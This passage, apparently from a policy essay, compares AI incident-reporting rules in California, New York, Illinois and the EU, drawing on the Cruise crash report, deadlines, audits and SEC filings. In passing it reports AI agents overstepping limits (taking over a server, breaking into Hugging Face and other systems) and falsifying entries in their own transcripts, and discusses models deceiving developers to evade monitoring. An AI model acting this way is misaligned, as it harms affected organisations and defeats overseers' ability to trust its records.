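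The video also hurt Cruise because the company had supplied it before filing the report, so it couldn't plausibly claim to have learned about the dragging later. Tesla, by contrast, could tell a court that it had searched for the crash data and failed to find it.

The wording of the form mattered too. Because it asked for post-crash details, anyone could see from the video what Cruise's report left out. If the form had asked only for a brief description of the accident, Cruise could have truthfully written that its car had hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and lawyers could have argued at length about whether that was complete.

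Cruise then reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes in which nobody died or was severely hurt. So the October reports were not the only ones with gaps. Only Cruise did this review, and an outsider with the videos might have found more gaps.

### Three state laws and the EU's rules

Three US states now have laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. The laws cover frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final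 version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, although its audits and some other duties start a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois House passed the Senate's text unamended.

The EU AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, adds deadlines that depend on the harm.

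| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure |
| **What starts the clock** | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred | Under the code, learning that the model was involved |
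| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **False statements** | Banned if about catastrophic risk, its management or the developer's own safety framework | Same as California | Same as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests |
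| **Records to keep** | Unredacted versions of published documents, for 5 years | Same as California | Same, plus the audit report while the model is in use and for 5 years after | Incident documentation, for 5 years under the code |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit; the code calls for outside evaluators in some cases |

All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They exempt incident reports from public records laws and excuse a developer's false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

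Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less if someone has died. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not investigate in a way that alters the system and might obscure the cause. The reporting sections of the three state laws don't protect evidence in this way.

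### Which incidents count

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It must be one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
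- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Few of the events that have worried people so far clearly fit California's reporting categories. Nobody was physically hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI could have been required to report it to California only under the fourth category. Some of the agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI designed the exercises to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the company would still have had to judge whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and it could have decided in good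 faith that it didn't.

The Tumbler Ridge account almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident, since OpenAI had not lost control of its model. So the states' 24-hour rule would not have required a call to the police, however imminent the reviewers thought the threat was. The break-in at the Medicare portal looks even less like a critical safety incident.

The EU's rules would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face much more easily. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, with no need to show that the breach increased the risk of a catastrophe.

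### When the clock starts

None of these deadlines starts when the incident happens. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so a 15-day deadline would not have started for at least six months. A company that rarely reads its transcripts can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

New York and Illinois make it harder for a developer to delay the start of the reporting period. In California, a developer might argue that it had not discovered an incident until its lawyers finished classifying it. In the other two states, the 72 hours begin once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if no one has reached a formal conclusion.

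The difference could have mattered in July 2026. OpenAI's staff found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. If the takeover had been a critical safety incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 8, three days before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Only the shorter deadline would have given officials a chance to act in time, though they might have done nothing with a report, and the takeover probably did not meet the definition.

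A regulator would also struggle to tell from a report alone whether it was late. The states require their reporting forms to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the date the developer found out about it. A report filed in late August about an incident in January could be on time or six months overdue, depending on when the developer found out.

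The developer's internal records would show when it discovered the event. If a security ticket from March described the reported event, the reporting deadline passed in March or April. A simple improvement would be for the offices that receive these reports to add a field for the date of discovery. A developer that entered a false date would then be making a specific claim that a single ticket could contradict.

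The requirement for a short and plain statement is also much looser than the one Cruise faced. A developer could write that "an agent accessed an outside system without permission" and leave out that it deleted records there. NHTSA's form had a place to report the dragging, but the state forms need not have one for what a model did after the initial incident.

The three state laws also have weaker rules on updates. NHTSA required a company to file a new report when it learned something important, whereas the state laws provide only that a developer "may" amend its first report. Anthropic published an account of its test incidents in July 2026 and later withdrew part of it. A developer that made the same mistake in a state filing would not have to correct it. The ban on misleading statements might not apply either if the developer had written the filing in good faith.

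### Checks on a false report

A false incident report may fall outside the state laws' ban on false statements. The ban covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk and whether it follows its safety framework, the document that sets out its procedures. If a model escapes its developer's control and one person dies, the developer must report the death, but a misleading detail in the report may not be a statement about catastrophic risk, such as a risk of 50 deaths. The state could still argue that a misleading report doesn't meet the reporting requirement, or rely on other laws against deceiving officials.

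The fines are small for companies of this size. California can recover up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer it can fine. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for not reporting. OpenAI's search of its old transcripts cost more than $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost as much as California's maximum fine for one unreported incident. A company that cared only about fines would have little reason to do such a search.

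Outsiders have few ways to check a developer's report. Members of the public can file reports in all three states, so a victim such as Hugging Face could send its own account for officials to compare with the developer's. But the states have to review only the reports from developers and may ignore the rest. California and Illinois also protect certain safety staff who report dangers or violations, which gives officials there another possible source inside the company.

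According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law has no audit requirement. Illinois does require an audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond California and New York.

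The Illinois auditor must be independent, so neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, which makes it an attestation by a named person, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

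The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, however, not its section on incident reports. An auditor would still examine some of the developer's incident handling, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to review every flagged transcript but has no records of such reviews, the auditor should report that. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the developer's incident reports with its logs, which is how an investigator would find an omission like Cruise's.

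The drafters of the Illinois law seem to have recognized the value of auditing incident reports. The law lets developers follow a federal rule instead if the state approves it, and one condition is that the rule must require independent audits of incident reporting. The federal rule would therefore have to be stricter on this point than the Illinois law.

The transcripts behind an incident report may also be gone by the time of an audit, because the three laws don't require a developer to keep them. Their record-keeping duties cover only the unredacted versions of published documents and, in Illinois, the audit report. A duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit might apply, but only if the developer could foresee one.

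### Publishing test results by release day

The same laws partly address late model cards, such as those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In all three states, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card with the same information is enough.

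Anyone can now check online whether a large developer has published a model card or report for a new frontier model. If it released the model in California in 2026 without either, it broke the law, whatever tests it had run internally. Calling the release a preview would probably not help, because the law covers any release that lets outsiders use the model, except one mainly for developing or evaluating it.

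The report is still weak evidence that the tests were good, or that they covered the released version, since developers don't have to give the dates of their tests. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a state lawyer could ask for it later and compare it with the redacted version.

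### What a filed report proves

A filed incident report proves what the developer told the authorities and when. It also shows that the developer knew about the incident by then. A lawyer could use the report against the developer on both points, even if everything else in it turned out to be wrong.

An incident report is much weaker evidence of what happened. Cruise's one-day report was good evidence that a crash had occurred, because a company has little reason to invent one, but poor evidence of how the car behaved afterwards. Admissions in these reports deserve more trust than reassurances, as was true of the published findings on the Hugging Face attack.

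The public will learn about the reports mainly from yearly summaries without names, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a developer files a false report, outsiders probably won't know unless the Attorney General sues or somebody leaks it. The Cruise case became public because the federal authorities published their settlements.

### What silence proves

Suppose a California official thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a critical safety incident, and that developers report 95% of the incidents they are required to report. Finding no report on file should lower the first estimate to about 5%, by the earlier calculation for missing records.

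Suppose the official instead wants to know whether the developer's models have caused any serious harm, including the many kinds outside the definition. If only one harmful incident in ten meets the definition, developers report about 9.5% of harmful incidents. The same empty file then lowers the official's estimate of the probability of serious harm only from 50% to about 48%. A company that told the press it had "never had a reportable incident" could be telling the truth even after several break-ins.

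Both calculations assume that developers find their incidents and that the official can see the file. A journalist can't see the file, so they can't conclude anything from not having heard of a report.

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States also file reports that anyone can read with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with those filings. It began with 9,001 incidents, but only 2,230, about a quarter, involved a company registered with the SEC. There were no filings to search for the rest, so the lack of filings is not evidence of what those companies were willing to admit.

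The researchers assigned each incident a risk type, then looked for that type in the company's filings from before and after the incident.

| Did the company disclose that type of risk before? | And afterwards? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Covered |
| No | Yes | Eventually disclosed |
| Yes | No | Dropped |
| No | No | Missed |

When the researchers sorted risks into seven broad domains, they classed 42% of incidents as missed. Even if a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% would still be missed.

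These figures make the companies' disclosure look better than it is. If a bank warns every year that its software "may produce biased results", an incident of bias there would fall in the covered category even if the bank never told investors about it. The share of incidents that companies describe in their filings must therefore be lower than the share outside the missed category, and could be much lower.

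A filing that mentions no AI incidents is also weak evidence to investors that none occurred. US securities law mainly concerns information that matters to a reasonable investor, and a chatbot's harm to one person may not affect a large company's finances. If companies mentioned 2% of their AI incidents, an investor who thought a company was 50% likely to have had one would still think it 49% likely after reading a filing that mentioned none.

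NHTSA's order made crash reports routine for the companies it named, with a fixed form and a one-day deadline. Officials can also compare them with police crash reports to estimate how many are missing. AI developers don't yet face a reporting requirement as routine, and most of their incidents leave no police report. The best substitutes for police reports are the logs of the affected organisations, but neither Services Australia nor the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-ins in their own systems.
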